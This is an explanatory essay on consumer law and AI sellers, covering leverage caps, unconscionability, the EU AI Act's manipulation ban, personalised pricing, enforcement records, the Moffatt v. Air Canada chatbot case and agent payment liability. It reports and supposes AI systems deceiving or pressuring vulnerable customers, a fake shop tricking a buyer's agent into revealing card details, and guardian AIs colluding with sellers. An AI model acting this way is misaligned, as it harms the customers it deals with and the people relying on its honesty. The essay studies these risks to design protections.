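A contract for differences, or CFD, is a bet on the price of something the trader does not own, such as a share or a currency. She pays a deposit, but her gains and losses depend on a much larger sum. With leverage of 100 to 1, a deposit of €1,000 gives her a €100,000 position, so she loses the whole deposit if the price moves 1 percent against her. National regulators in the EU found that between 74 and 89 percent of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor.

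In August 2018 the European securities regulator limited what providers could offer ordinary customers, as set out by ESMA (2018):

| Bet on | Maximum leverage | Price move equal to the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Major currencies | 30 to 1 | 3.3% |
| Other currencies, gold, major share indices | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10 to 1 | 10% |
| Individual shares | 5 to 1 | 20% |
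| Cryptocurrencies | 2 to 1 | 50% |

Providers also had to close a customer's bets once her account fell to half the required deposits, and could not make her pay more than the account held. ESMA banned bonuses for trading and required each provider to state the percentage of its customers who lost money. These rules were temporary, but nearly every EU country adopted permanent versions in 2019.

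A year and a half later, ESMA (2020) reported that customers' average costs had fallen significantly under the limits, and that forced closures and accounts ending below zero had become rarer. But the share of customers who made money had hardly changed.

Two studies used data from international trading platforms, where the EU limits covered some customers but not others. Eliner (2022), in *Essays on the Behavior and Performance of Retail Investors*, found that the limits raised monthly returns by 0.052 percentage points, mostly by lowering trading costs. On €10,000, that is about €5 a month. The limits helped people more if they had failed a question about how leverage works, had little experience or otherwise seemed unsuited to it. A rule that does not rely on customers' understanding should help these people more.

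Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, looked for ways in which traders undid the limits. A bet's risk is roughly

risk = volatility of the asset × leverage

so a trader who loses leverage can choose a wilder asset. The traders whom the limits affected moved to shares that were about 7 percent more volatile and traded cryptocurrencies more often. If such a trader had used leverage of 10 and now used 5, her risk would still fall by about 46 percent (5 × 1.07 = 5.35, compared with 10). On average returns improved, but those who had used high leverage before did not earn more afterwards.

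Some customers left the protected market. Euromoney's *Europe’s retail FX CFD ban ‘ineffective’ before being scrapped* quotes an industry critic as saying that traders had gone abroad, where they had their old terms but no EU safeguards. ESMA reported that firms were pointing clients to affiliates outside the EU and that more clients were becoming "professional", a status that removes the limits. It also warned providers that merely comparing the leverage available to retail and professional clients counts as an improper incentive (ESMA). An AI counterparty would have to withhold that comparison even if a customer asked for it.

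Sellers can also rename the bet. ESMA has told firms that "perpetual futures" on cryptocurrencies probably fall under the CFD limits whatever firms call them, according to FX News Group's *ESMA warns perpetual futures likely to fall within scope of CFD intervention*.

Australia introduced similar limits in March 2021. Customers' total net losses then fell by 91 percent (Bragg 2022, *CFD product intervention order extended by ASIC*), although total losses can also fall when people stop trading or market conditions improve. The limits expire in May 2027, and the regulator plans to consult on extending them (Chmiel 2026, *ASIC Sets Q4 Consultation on CFD Leverage Rules Ahead of 2027 Expiry*).

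### Deals too unfair to enforce

Fixed limits cover only what lawmakers anticipated. For the rest, courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable deal, meaning one that is grossly unfair and was unfairly obtained. American courts look at both the terms themselves (substantive unconscionability) and how the parties reached the deal (procedural unconscionability), for example whether the buyer had any real choice or the seller hid a term in small print.

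Courts generally require some unfairness in both the bargaining and the terms, but many use a sliding scale, on which a very harsh term makes up for weak evidence of unfair bargaining. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes a California case about a $99,000 loan at 200 percent interest, ten times the standard rate, to a borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere. The rate was so extreme that the court was willing to assume the bargaining was only slightly unfair.

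The sliding scale is fairly well suited to cases involving AI sellers. A customer may struggle to prove how a chatbot wore her down over an hour, but she can easily show that she paid ten times the usual price. But under the American rule, courts consider only whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it, so the rule is a poor fit for an algorithm that sets a low price at first and raises it later.

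European law can strike down many harsh terms even when the price is not outrageous. Under a 1993 directive, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. But courts generally may not use the directive to review the price itself if the contract states it clearly, and they may review only terms that were not individually negotiated. Businesses used to rely on standard contracts because negotiating the small print with every customer was too expensive, but an AI system can do it. It could offer a customer $2 off for giving up her right to sue, and the company could then argue that she had negotiated the term and lost the directive's protection. Lawmakers could close this gap by treating any term that an AI system proposes as not individually negotiated.

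### A company's system instead of its state of mind

Judges in Australia, England and Singapore developed their own versions of unconscionability. These generally require that the stronger party knew, or at least had reason to know, of the other's weakness and exploited it, a test that is hard to apply when a machine makes the deal.

Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the seller should not profit from the buyers' mistake. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, found that he had not known of any such mistake, and upheld the trades. That approach made some sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It makes much less sense for a system that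 learned its behaviour from data, since its developers may not know how it will treat a particular customer.

Cheong and Zou propose judging the company's "system of conduct" instead. They take the idea from Australia's consumer law, which can apply to a system even if nobody identifies a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), an online college had removed two enrolment checks that protected people from misconduct by its recruiters and from staying enrolled on unsuitable courses. The government paid the college's fees, and students who were still enrolled on a certain date owed the money to the government. The college knew that the checks reduced these risks, but removed them to increase its profits. Australia's High Court inferred the college's intentions from how it had designed the process.

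The same reasoning could apply to a pricing algorithm that gives poor customers worse terms because it predicts from the data that they are less likely to complain. Even where no manager planned this, Cheong and Zou would hold the company responsible if it removed safeguards against such results, or recognised the risk and never added any.

The college is an easy case because it had safeguards and removed them. A new AI company may never have had any, but its tests of rival versions of a chatbot leave a record. If the company sees that one version sells mainly to people who misunderstand the fees, and keeps it because it sells more, a court could treat that choice much as the High Court treated the college's removal of its checks. The law would also need to require companies to test for misunderstanding, because they might otherwise avoid measuring it.

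### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act restricts the persuasion rather than the deal. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can be financial. An authority need not prove that the company meant to distort anyone's choice, because it is enough that the system has that effect.

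A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, but it does not list grief or exhaustion. Like the first ban, it applies only where there is a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

If a pension company's AI falsely told the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings that her old plan was about to raise its fees, the first ban might well apply. The lie would be a deceptive technique, and moving to the more expensive product would cost her $73,000 over 20 years. If the AI instead told her only carefully chosen truths, an authority would have to show that it had gone beyond lawful persuasion, which the European Commission's guidelines leave outside the ban. The ban also requires significant harm, and a shopper who overpays $20 for a coat hasn't suffered that. But the Act mentions harm to groups, which may let an authority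 add up many small losses.

The Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to cover some practices that fall below this threshold, including misleading website designs, addictive features, subscription traps and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face binding rules for several years.

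### One price for each customer

Lawmakers have mostly responded to personalised prices by requiring notices. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. Since November 2025, New York has enforced a similar law that requires the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither law requires sellers to tell a customer whether she is paying more than other people, which is what she would need to know. Legislators in California, Colorado and other states have proposed bans.

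A ban on personal prices could help customers or hurt them. Suppose a product costs the seller $40, and one customer would pay $100 for it while another would pay $60. With personal prices, the seller charges each customer the most they will pay and sells to both. Under a ban, it must set one price. It earns $60 if it charges $100 and sells only to the first customer, or $40 if it charges $60 and sells to both. It therefore charges $100, so the second customer goes without and the first saves nothing. But if the second customer would pay $75, the seller earns more by charging $75 and selling to both, for a profit of $70, and the first customer saves $25.

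A complete ban on personal pricing would also stop AI systems from haggling, since every haggled price is personal. A narrower rule could list the facts that a seller may not use, such as a customer's low phone battery or failure to shop around. Britain has had a rule of this kind for home and car insurance since January 2022. Insurers may not charge a customer more to renew than they would charge her as a new customer, so they can no longer use her loyalty to raise the price. An inspector can test this by comparing a renewal quote with a new-customer quote for the same person.

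### Are terms easier to police than talk?

An authority can check a payday loan against the British cap using only the contract and the payment dates. To enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it has to work out what technique the system used and what the customer would have done without it. Experiments with invented customers can help identify the technique, but finding out what customers would otherwise have done requires trials with real people, because invented customers have no real decisions for the system to distort.

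A limit on terms also makes persuasion less profitable. Britain caps the yearly charge at 0.75 percent in the standard funds of workplace pensions that employers must provide. If a similar cap applied to the product that charges the woman 1 percent, switching would cost her about $51,000 over 20 years instead of $73,000. The loss would still be large because a cap for the whole market has to allow funds with good reasons to charge more than 0.2 percent. A cap on each sale also doesn't limit the number of sales, so a chatbot that may charge only £48 for a loan can still persuade someone to take out six.

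The harm from blocking good deals depends on who loses access to them. If the FCA was right to forecast that 11 percent of payday borrowers would lose access to loans, and the 760,000 borrowers who saved £150 million a year were the other 89 percent, then about 94,000 people lost access. They would have to be about £1,600 a year worse off, on average, to cancel out those savings. That seems unlikely for people who borrow a few hundred pounds at a time, although someone who loses her job because she can't pay for a car repair may lose far more.

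Bans do the least harm when they cover terms that well-informed customers would almost never accept, such as liability for trading losses larger than the whole account. Lawmakers have had to guess which terms those are, because so few customers read contracts. Users' agents could provide better evidence. If capable agents with very different users all reject a term, even when offered a discount to accept it, banning it would protect people without an agent and take little from anyone else.

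## Who finds the breaches, and who pays?

A cap or a ban does little for customers if nobody notices when a company breaks it. Suppose a company illegally overcharges 1,000 customers by $10,000 each. A tenth of them notice, half of those complain, and 60 percent of the complaints succeed. The number of customers who get their money back is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30

and the company keeps $9.7 million of the $10 million. If every complaint succeeded, it would still repay only 50 people. If half the customers noticed, it would repay 150. Fairer hearings for people who already complain would therefore help less than finding the people who don't know they have lost anything.

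### Advisers with a record

The records on American financial advisers are unusually good because the brokerage regulator FINRA publishes each adviser's history of complaints and penalties. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted only six of the 23 kinds of entry as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one such entry. The median payment to a customer was $40,000.

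Bad luck can't explain the pattern. In any one year, about 0.6 percent of advisers received a new misconduct entry, and those with one stayed in the data for another 3.6 years on average. If misconduct struck at random, the share of them with a second entry would be about

1 − 0.994^3.6 = 0.02, or 2 percent

The actual share was 27 percent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

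About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more people with similar records. Anyone can look up an adviser's record, but Egan and colleagues suspect that many clients don't know these records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors and in counties with many elderly or less educated people. The true rates of misconduct are probably higher, since the records include only what somebody discovered.

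An AI adviser's faults can persist much as a human adviser's can. A company that withdraws a chatbot after complaints can relaunch the same model under another name, and other companies may already be using it. A public record like FINRA's would therefore have to list the product's name, the underlying model and the company that deployed it. A user's agent could check this record before every purchase, which few people would do themselves.

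### Private arbitration

Even a customer who notices a loss often can't sue. American brokerages, and many banks, phone companies and online shops, require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. FINRA, which runs the system for brokerages, sends both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the customer would strike those who favour the industry, the firm would strike those who favour customers, and a more neutral arbitrator would hear the case.

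Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 percent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Brokerages reportedly keep their own rankings of arbitrators, while most customers know nothing about the arbitrators they can choose from. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so even a fair-minded one has a reason to lean towards the brokerages. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the average award would be $60,000 higher if neither side had any say in the choice. They also estimated that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from pleasing the firms.

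Past awards are public, so a customer's AI agent could rank the arbitrators just as brokerages do. Customers who hired a lawyer specialising in arbitration were already at less of a disadvantage, and the model suggests that competition between arbitrators benefits customers once both sides are informed.

About 69 percent of customer arbitration cases end in a settlement, usually with some money for the customer, according to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* reports that in the first nine months of 2026, customers won damages in 58 of the 238 cases that arbitrators decided, or 24 percent. That rate understates how well customers do in arbitration, because the decided cases are a small and untypical group. Cases that went to a regular hearing took more than 16 months on average.

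Customers who win may still not get paid. Firms and brokers failed to pay about 37% of the money that arbitrators awarded to customers in 2024, according to *Investors’ Attorneys Want $100M FINRA Fee Rebate for Unpaid Arbitration Awards*, a statement from PIABA, a group of investors' lawyers.

### A free ombudsman

In Britain, a customer can take a dispute with a financial firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable, at no charge to the customer. The service received 214,600 complaints in the year to March 2026 and upheld 30 percent of complaints that year, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Customers or their friends and family brought about 82 percent of the cases. These numbers aren't directly comparable with FINRA's, because the ombudsman also covers bank accounts, insurance and car loans.

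The service is quicker than an arbitration hearing but not cheap to run. Excluding disputes about car-loan commissions, it resolved 77 percent of cases within six months, at an average cost of £1,174 per case, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Firms pay £650 for each case after their first three, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. A bank can therefore save money by settling a small complaint before it reaches the ombudsman, even if the bank would probably have won.

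But the ombudsman helps only people who complain. It resolved 299 complaints about investment advice that year, Financial Planning Today reports, although several million Britons receive financial advice each year. Complaints about pensions are counted separately, but the number is still very small. The low number could mean that most advice is good, or that clients rarely find out when it is bad. The ombudsman upheld 44 percent of the complaints it received.

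### Fewer federal inspections

A regulator can inspect a company's records without waiting for complaints. The main American regulator for consumer finance, the CFPB, now inspects much less. In February 2025 its acting directors ordered staff to stop work, which paused 80 investigations. Over the following year the bureau opened only two new investigations and dropped 18 lawsuits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the bureau's inspector general. The CFPB completed 200 examinations in 2024 but planned only 64 for 2026.

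Monthly complaints to the bureau rose from about 534,700 in January 2025 to about 897,000 in June 2026. Nearly all of them go automatically to the company concerned. The bureau has made digital payments a lower priority just as companies are introducing AI agents that make payments.

The bureau's leadership regards most of the dropped lawsuits as overreach. The inspector general took no position on how much enforcement is enough. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee estimate that the dropped enforcement matters cost consumers $3.5 billion. By July 2026 the bureau had also cancelled or changed at least 23 settlements it had won, according to *Enforcement Actions Derailed Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a factsheet from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. A court order has so far prevented mass layoffs at the bureau. The part of the case about layoffs resumes once the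 Senate confirms a new director, or on 4 January 2027 at the latest.

FINRA also brought about 23 percent fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. The lawyers Kornfeld and Gehn expect state regulators and private lawsuits to make up for part of the drop in federal enforcement, although arbitration clauses will block many of the lawsuits.

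### Can a company blame its chatbot?

When an AI system misleads a customer, its owner may try to deny responsibility for what it said. Air Canada did this to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because it did not allow such claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

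In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

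Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims ruling, but its treatment of evidence could be useful to them. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so nobody disputed what the chatbot wrote. The size of the discount was less certain. Air Canada knew its own fares but produced no evidence of them, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. Courts could likewise accept a customer's account of a conversation if the company has deleted the transcript.

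Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes the same view of responsibility. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

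In one of the guidance's examples, a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Before launch, the shop should test whether the agent respects customers' legal rights and any longer returns period the shop has promised. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent is turning down valid claims, the shop should quickly correct its instructions. A service that uses an agent to find people the cheapest deals should also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

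A fine of 10 percent of turnover is large enough to matter even if the chance of being fined is small. If a shop with a turnover of £1 billion saves £2 million by wrongly refusing refunds, a one in 50 chance of a £100 million fine would, on average, cancel the gain. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the fine were £5 million, the chance would have to exceed 40 percent for the shop to lose money on average.

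Human review may also miss a great deal, and the guidance doesn't set a minimum number of conversations to read. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and misleads the customer in 100 of them. An employee who reads 200 conversations at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding even one of those. The shop could have other AI systems read every conversation, but they might overlook the same mistakes if they run on the same model as the agent.

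### When a user's own agent buys the wrong thing

The CMA's guidance covers agents that work for a business. A customer whose own agent makes a mistake is in a weaker position, at least in the United States. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American banking trade group, gives the example of a customer who asks for five apples and whose agent orders 500. The shop has delivered what the agent ordered, and the law generally treats contracts made by software as valid.

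A 1978 law on electronic payments limits how much a customer can lose when a thief uses her debit card. She loses at most $50 if she reports the problem within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days. The bank also has to prove that she authorised a disputed payment. But this protection may not apply if she gave her card to someone who then spent more than she allowed, unless she had already told the bank to stop that person's payments. A user who gives an AI agent her card details may be in the same position.

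Credit-card law raises a similar problem because its $50 limit on a cardholder's loss does not apply if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear how either law applies to AI agents. Its members would benefit if users bore the loss, but the association presents the uncertainty as a danger to consumers.

A user may have a stronger claim if a criminal deceives her agent than if the agent makes its own mistake, such as misreading "five" as "500". The exception for people she trusted with her card doesn't apply to a thief who obtained the card by fraud. If a fake shop tricks her agent into revealing her card details, the thief's later purchases would probably count as unauthorised.

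The big card networks promise cardholders more than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised payments and additional rights to reverse a charge. Newer payment systems, some of them based on cryptocurrency, may be cheaper for shops but offer fewer protections. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose one of these systems without its user realising she has given up those protections.

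She could also make a claim against the agent's provider, but its terms probably include an arbitration clause, and few people would pursue a claim over 495 apples. European law is not much clearer. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, finds little in existing EU rules on how to divide such a loss between the user, the agent's provider and the seller. EU shoppers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover fresh fruit.

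The provider should normally bear the loss when an agent goes outside its user's instructions. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and loses $50 on average, covering every mistake would cost the provider five cents per purchase. It could include this in its price, and would save money by making the agent more accurate. A user can't improve the agent and may not be able to afford one large mistake. But she should pay for a purchase that followed her instructions, since the provider would otherwise be insuring her against changing her mind.

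This division works only with a reliable record of what she asked for. Busch proposes building information, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. An order could then include the user's limits, such as no more than ten apples or $20. If the shop's software accepted an order over those limits, the shop would bear the loss.

### Losses that nobody notices

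Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake because Air Canada refused the refund. If the chatbot had wrongly said that the airline offered no bereavement fares, Moffatt would have paid full price and seen no reason to complain. People with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market didn't seem to notice their losses either.

British car buyers had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Some lenders let car dealers choose the interest rate on a customer's loan and paid them more commission for a higher one. The FCA uncovered the harm in 2019, partly by analysing lenders' records, and banned the practice in 2021. Most complaints came later, after the commissions had become a public scandal. The ombudsman received 73,328 complaints about car-loan commissions in the year to March 2025.

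AI sellers could overcharge people in ways that are just as hard to notice, so inspectors would have to look for the harm themselves. They could start with the logs, where they might find a false claim about fees or an attempt to pressure someone who has just mentioned a bereavement. A transcript doesn't show whether another customer got a better offer. Inspectors could check that with automated mystery shopping, but only in the situations they think to test.

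Comparing results across real customers can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a lender's chatbot arranges 50,000 loans of $10,000 each. The 20,000 borrowers who said they needed the money urgently pay 9.5 percent interest, and the other 30,000 pay 9 percent. The urgent borrowers each pay about $50 more a year, or about $1 million in total. The lender may reply that these borrowers are riskier. An inspector can check this by comparing the share of each group that fails to repay. If the shares are the same and the loans are otherwise alike, risk doesn't explain the higher rate.

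This takes time, since some borrowers default only after several years. The inspector also needs to link each conversation to the loan that followed, which she can't do from transcripts alone. But it addresses harm that individual complaints never would. Hardly anyone would sue over $50, and the British ombudsman would spend far more than that on a single case. A regulator could order the lender to repay the whole $1 million at once.

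### What can a regulator ask for?

Financial regulators can already obtain much of this evidence. American brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, including messages their chatbots send to customers. In Britain, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. That is close to the comparison in the loan example, but firms monitor themselves and may not do it thoroughly.

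Outside finance, regulators can often demand records but can't be sure the records exist. The CMA can order a company to hand over information for an investigation, but its guidance on AI agents doesn't tell businesses to keep transcripts. The FTC can require companies to report on their practices even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for assessing people's creditworthiness but not ordinary sales chatbots.

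Regulators also have few general powers to test a company's AI system from the inside. The CMA can order a demonstration or test from the handful of technology companies it has designated as especially powerful in digital markets, but not from an ordinary shop that uses a chatbot. To test whether commission biases a system's advice, inspectors need a copy of the system with the commission switched off. They may also need an old version of the model to check how it treated customers six months ago.

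A stronger law would require companies to keep transcripts, prices, the AI system's instructions and a record of which model version dealt with each customer. It would also give inspectors access to a test copy of the system. Since the transcripts may describe people's illnesses and debts, inspectors could work with the names removed until they needed to arrange refunds. But the law would do little without enough inspectors, and a regulator that plans 64 examinations in a year will miss most companies.

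When inspectors find overcharging, the company should have to identify the victims from its own records and pay them without waiting for claims. The FCA can already set up such schemes. In the earlier example, all 1,000 overcharged customers would get their money back instead of 30. A start-up might not have $10 million to pay them, just as some brokers never pay arbitration awards. Companies whose AI systems give financial advice or handle customers' money should therefore have to carry insurance.

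## What protects people who cannot judge a deal at all?

Most protections depend on a person or agent on the customer's side who can eventually tell a good deal from a bad one. Inspectors, for example, can order refunds only after somebody has recognised that customers overpaid. If AI systems become far more capable than people, they may offer deals that neither the customer nor any human helper can evaluate. The law already deals with people in roughly that position when a child or an adult with severe dementia signs a contract.

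### A used car and eleven waistcoats

Under American common law, someone under 18 can back out of a contract, while the adult on the other side has to keep it. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), a boy in Wisconsin had agreed to buy a used Oldsmobile for $1,250 and had paid $1,100 when the engine failed. The state's Supreme Court gave him all his money back and charged him nothing for using the car or for the damage vandals had done to it.

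This makes children risky customers. Suppose a dealer earns $200 on each car that stays sold and loses $1,000 on each one that comes back wrecked. If a share *p* of young buyers back out, selling to them pays only when

(1 − *p*) × $200 > *p* × $1,000

which means that fewer than one in six may do so. Many sellers therefore refuse to deal with minors or ask a parent to sign as well. The rule probably protects children less by undoing contracts than by discouraging adults from offering them.

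Courts have softened the rule in two ways so that some trade with minors can continue. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), Tennessee's Supreme Court held that a minor who backs out of a fair deal may have to pay for the use he got from the goods. Minors must also pay a reasonable price for necessaries, such as food and clothing, whatever price they agreed to. A shopkeeper can therefore safely sell a hungry boy a meal but gains nothing by overcharging him. In *Nash v. Inman* (1908), an English court refused to make a Cambridge student pay his tailor for eleven fancy waistcoats, because his father had already bought him plenty of clothes.

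A person who signs a contract as a minor can usually still back out for a reasonable time after turning 18. In effect, the law lets him review the deal once he is old enough to judge it. An adult dealing with a superhuman AI has no such prospect, because her judgment will not catch up with the AI's.

### Adults who do not understand

Contract law normally considers only what people say and do, so someone who clicks "I agree" without understanding a word has still agreed. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, quotes an American judge who thought that a contract would not change even if twenty bishops testified that one party had privately meant something else. Linarelli compares this with the Turing test, which a machine passes if its answers look human, and argues that an advanced AI could therefore be a party to a contract. Nancy Kim, reviewing the article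 for Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, observes that contract law requires very little of the people who make contracts.

Mental incapacity is an exception. Under the American rules that Linarelli describes, a person can undo a contract if mental illness or disability left her unable to understand it reasonably. She can also undo it if she understood it but could not act reasonably, provided the other side had reason to know of her condition. She may lose this right if the terms were fair, the other side did not know of her condition and both sides have already carried out the deal. English law, as Linarelli reads it, protects her only if the other side actually knew of her condition.

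If it never mattered whether sellers knew that a customer could not judge a deal, they would be wary of anyone who seemed old, but if only actual knowledge counts, they do better by not looking closely. AI makes the American "reason to know" approach more useful, because a system that has talked to a customer for an hour may notice that she keeps asking the same question or has forgotten what she is buying. The company would then have had reason to know that she could not judge the deal. Under the test that Cheong and Zou propose, training the system to ignore such signs could count against the company.

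These protections don't help an ordinary adult who deals with a far more capable AI. Capacity depends on whether she can understand the transaction in a reasonable manner, not on how much more capable the other side is. Lawmakers could instead define capacity by comparing the two parties, but then nearly every adult might lack capacity when dealing with the strongest systems, and a rule written for a small minority would cover most of the economy.

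### When somebody else decides

If an adult can no longer manage her affairs, a court may appoint a guardian to decide for her. Some American states call a guardian who manages only money a "conservator." Once a guardian controls her property, she generally cannot make binding contracts herself, so a salesman has to persuade the guardian instead. By a common estimate, about 1.3 million American adults have a guardian or conservator, and these arrangements cover at least $50 billion in assets.

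A guardian has power over someone who may be unable to complain, and often collects fees from that person's savings. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the requirements for certification as guardians in the four states where they applied. The office chose the 20 cases because abuse had occurred, so they don't show how common abuse is. In 2016 the office reported that nobody knew, because courts kept too little data.

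Even with an honest guardian, a person may lose the right to choose where she lives, to marry or to vote, depending on the state and the court's order. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship that ended in 2021. During that time she released albums and performed in Las Vegas, but her father controlled her finances for most of it. A court can find someone unable to manage her affairs even while other people earn money from her work, and those people then have a reason to keep the arrangement going.

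These problems have led many countries towards supported decision-making, in which a person makes her own choices after people she trusts explain the options. The United Nations disability convention of 2006 requires governments to provide such support. The committee that oversees the convention says such support should replace guardianship, although many countries have kept both. In 2013 a Virginia judge allowed Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, to live with the friends she had chosen instead of in a group home. The friends became her guardians for one year while they helped her prepare to make her own decisions. In 2015 Texas passed the first American law recognising formal support agreements.

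The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. It comes mostly from small pilot projects whose participants had volunteered and already had reliable friends or relatives. A supporter can also manipulate the person they are helping, and courts supervise supporters less than guardians. If the person cannot follow even the simplest explanation of a decision, whoever explains it is effectively making it.

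### Guardian AIs

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, "very tentatively" suggest protections for a time when powerful AIs can easily persuade people. People would have to use special interfaces or "guardian AIs" when dealing with such systems, to limit their exposure to extreme persuasion. Until more precise defences exist, the law would restrict any use of extreme persuasion. They also suggest stricter standards for informed consent and laws against deception by AIs in some areas.

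A special interface could be as simple as a form. Suppose a pension company uses an AI to persuade the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings to move her money. The AI could fill in the fees, the penalties for leaving and the terms of any guarantee, but it could not talk to her. This would remove much of its influence, since the chatbot in the e-book experiment swayed shoppers mainly by what it said. But she would also lose any honest explanations the AI could give, and the form would not protect her if its figures described an investment that no human understands.

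A guardian AI could deal with harder cases. It would read everything the seller's AI wrote, question that AI, check its claims and pass on only what the buyer needed. This goes beyond independent advice, because the seller's arguments would reach the buyer only through the guardian. The guardian could also refuse a deal that the buyer wanted.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that some changes to what people want also remove the wish to reverse those changes. A right to undo contracts would not address this danger. If an AI persuades the woman that she has always wanted the new product, she may never consider cancelling, even though she is free to. For digital minds, they suggest letting an earlier saved copy approve or veto later changes. Humans cannot save copies of themselves, but the woman could set limits before she talks to any seller, such as moving no more than $20,000 in a month. Her guardian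 could enforce those limits until a waiting period had passed, even if she changed her mind sooner.

### Who checks the guardian?

A human guardian is usually about as capable as the person selling to the ward, and a judge can understand the guardian's accounts. A guardian AI would have to be about as capable as the seller's AI, so the ward could not follow its reasoning, and perhaps the judge couldn't either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that it would be hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy, especially one capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. Even if the experts who built it could verify this, everyone else would have to trust them.

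They think such trust could spread through chains. Each person would rely on some authority that can check an AI, and people would gain confidence when AIs checked by different authorities agree. That agreement is weaker evidence if the AIs make the same mistakes or collude. If three AI guardians each approve one bad deal in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will approve only one bad deal in 1,000. If they learned the same mistaken beliefs about investing from the same texts, the figure could be close to one in ten.

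Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. If the two sides build the bot together, the less sophisticated side may miss a hidden flaw, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that this side could design the bot and the other could inspect it. For consumers, this means that people acting for the customer should build her guardian, and the seller's AI may at most check it for errors. The method fails if the less sophisticated side cannot build a capable enough bot. If people can build only guardians they understand, those guardians may be too weak.

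Inspectors could test a guardian with deals they already know to be bad, or compare how people with different guardians fare over the years. Neither method works for a new kind of deal, because no one has yet seen how it turns out.

A guardian AI is therefore safer with the power to refuse deals than with the power to agree to them. A faulty guardian that can only block deals will make the woman miss some good ones, but one that can also sign for her can give away everything she owns. Even a guardian that can only refuse could do harm by colluding with one seller to block all the others, so she should be able to appeal to another guardian built by different people.

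### Adults as wards

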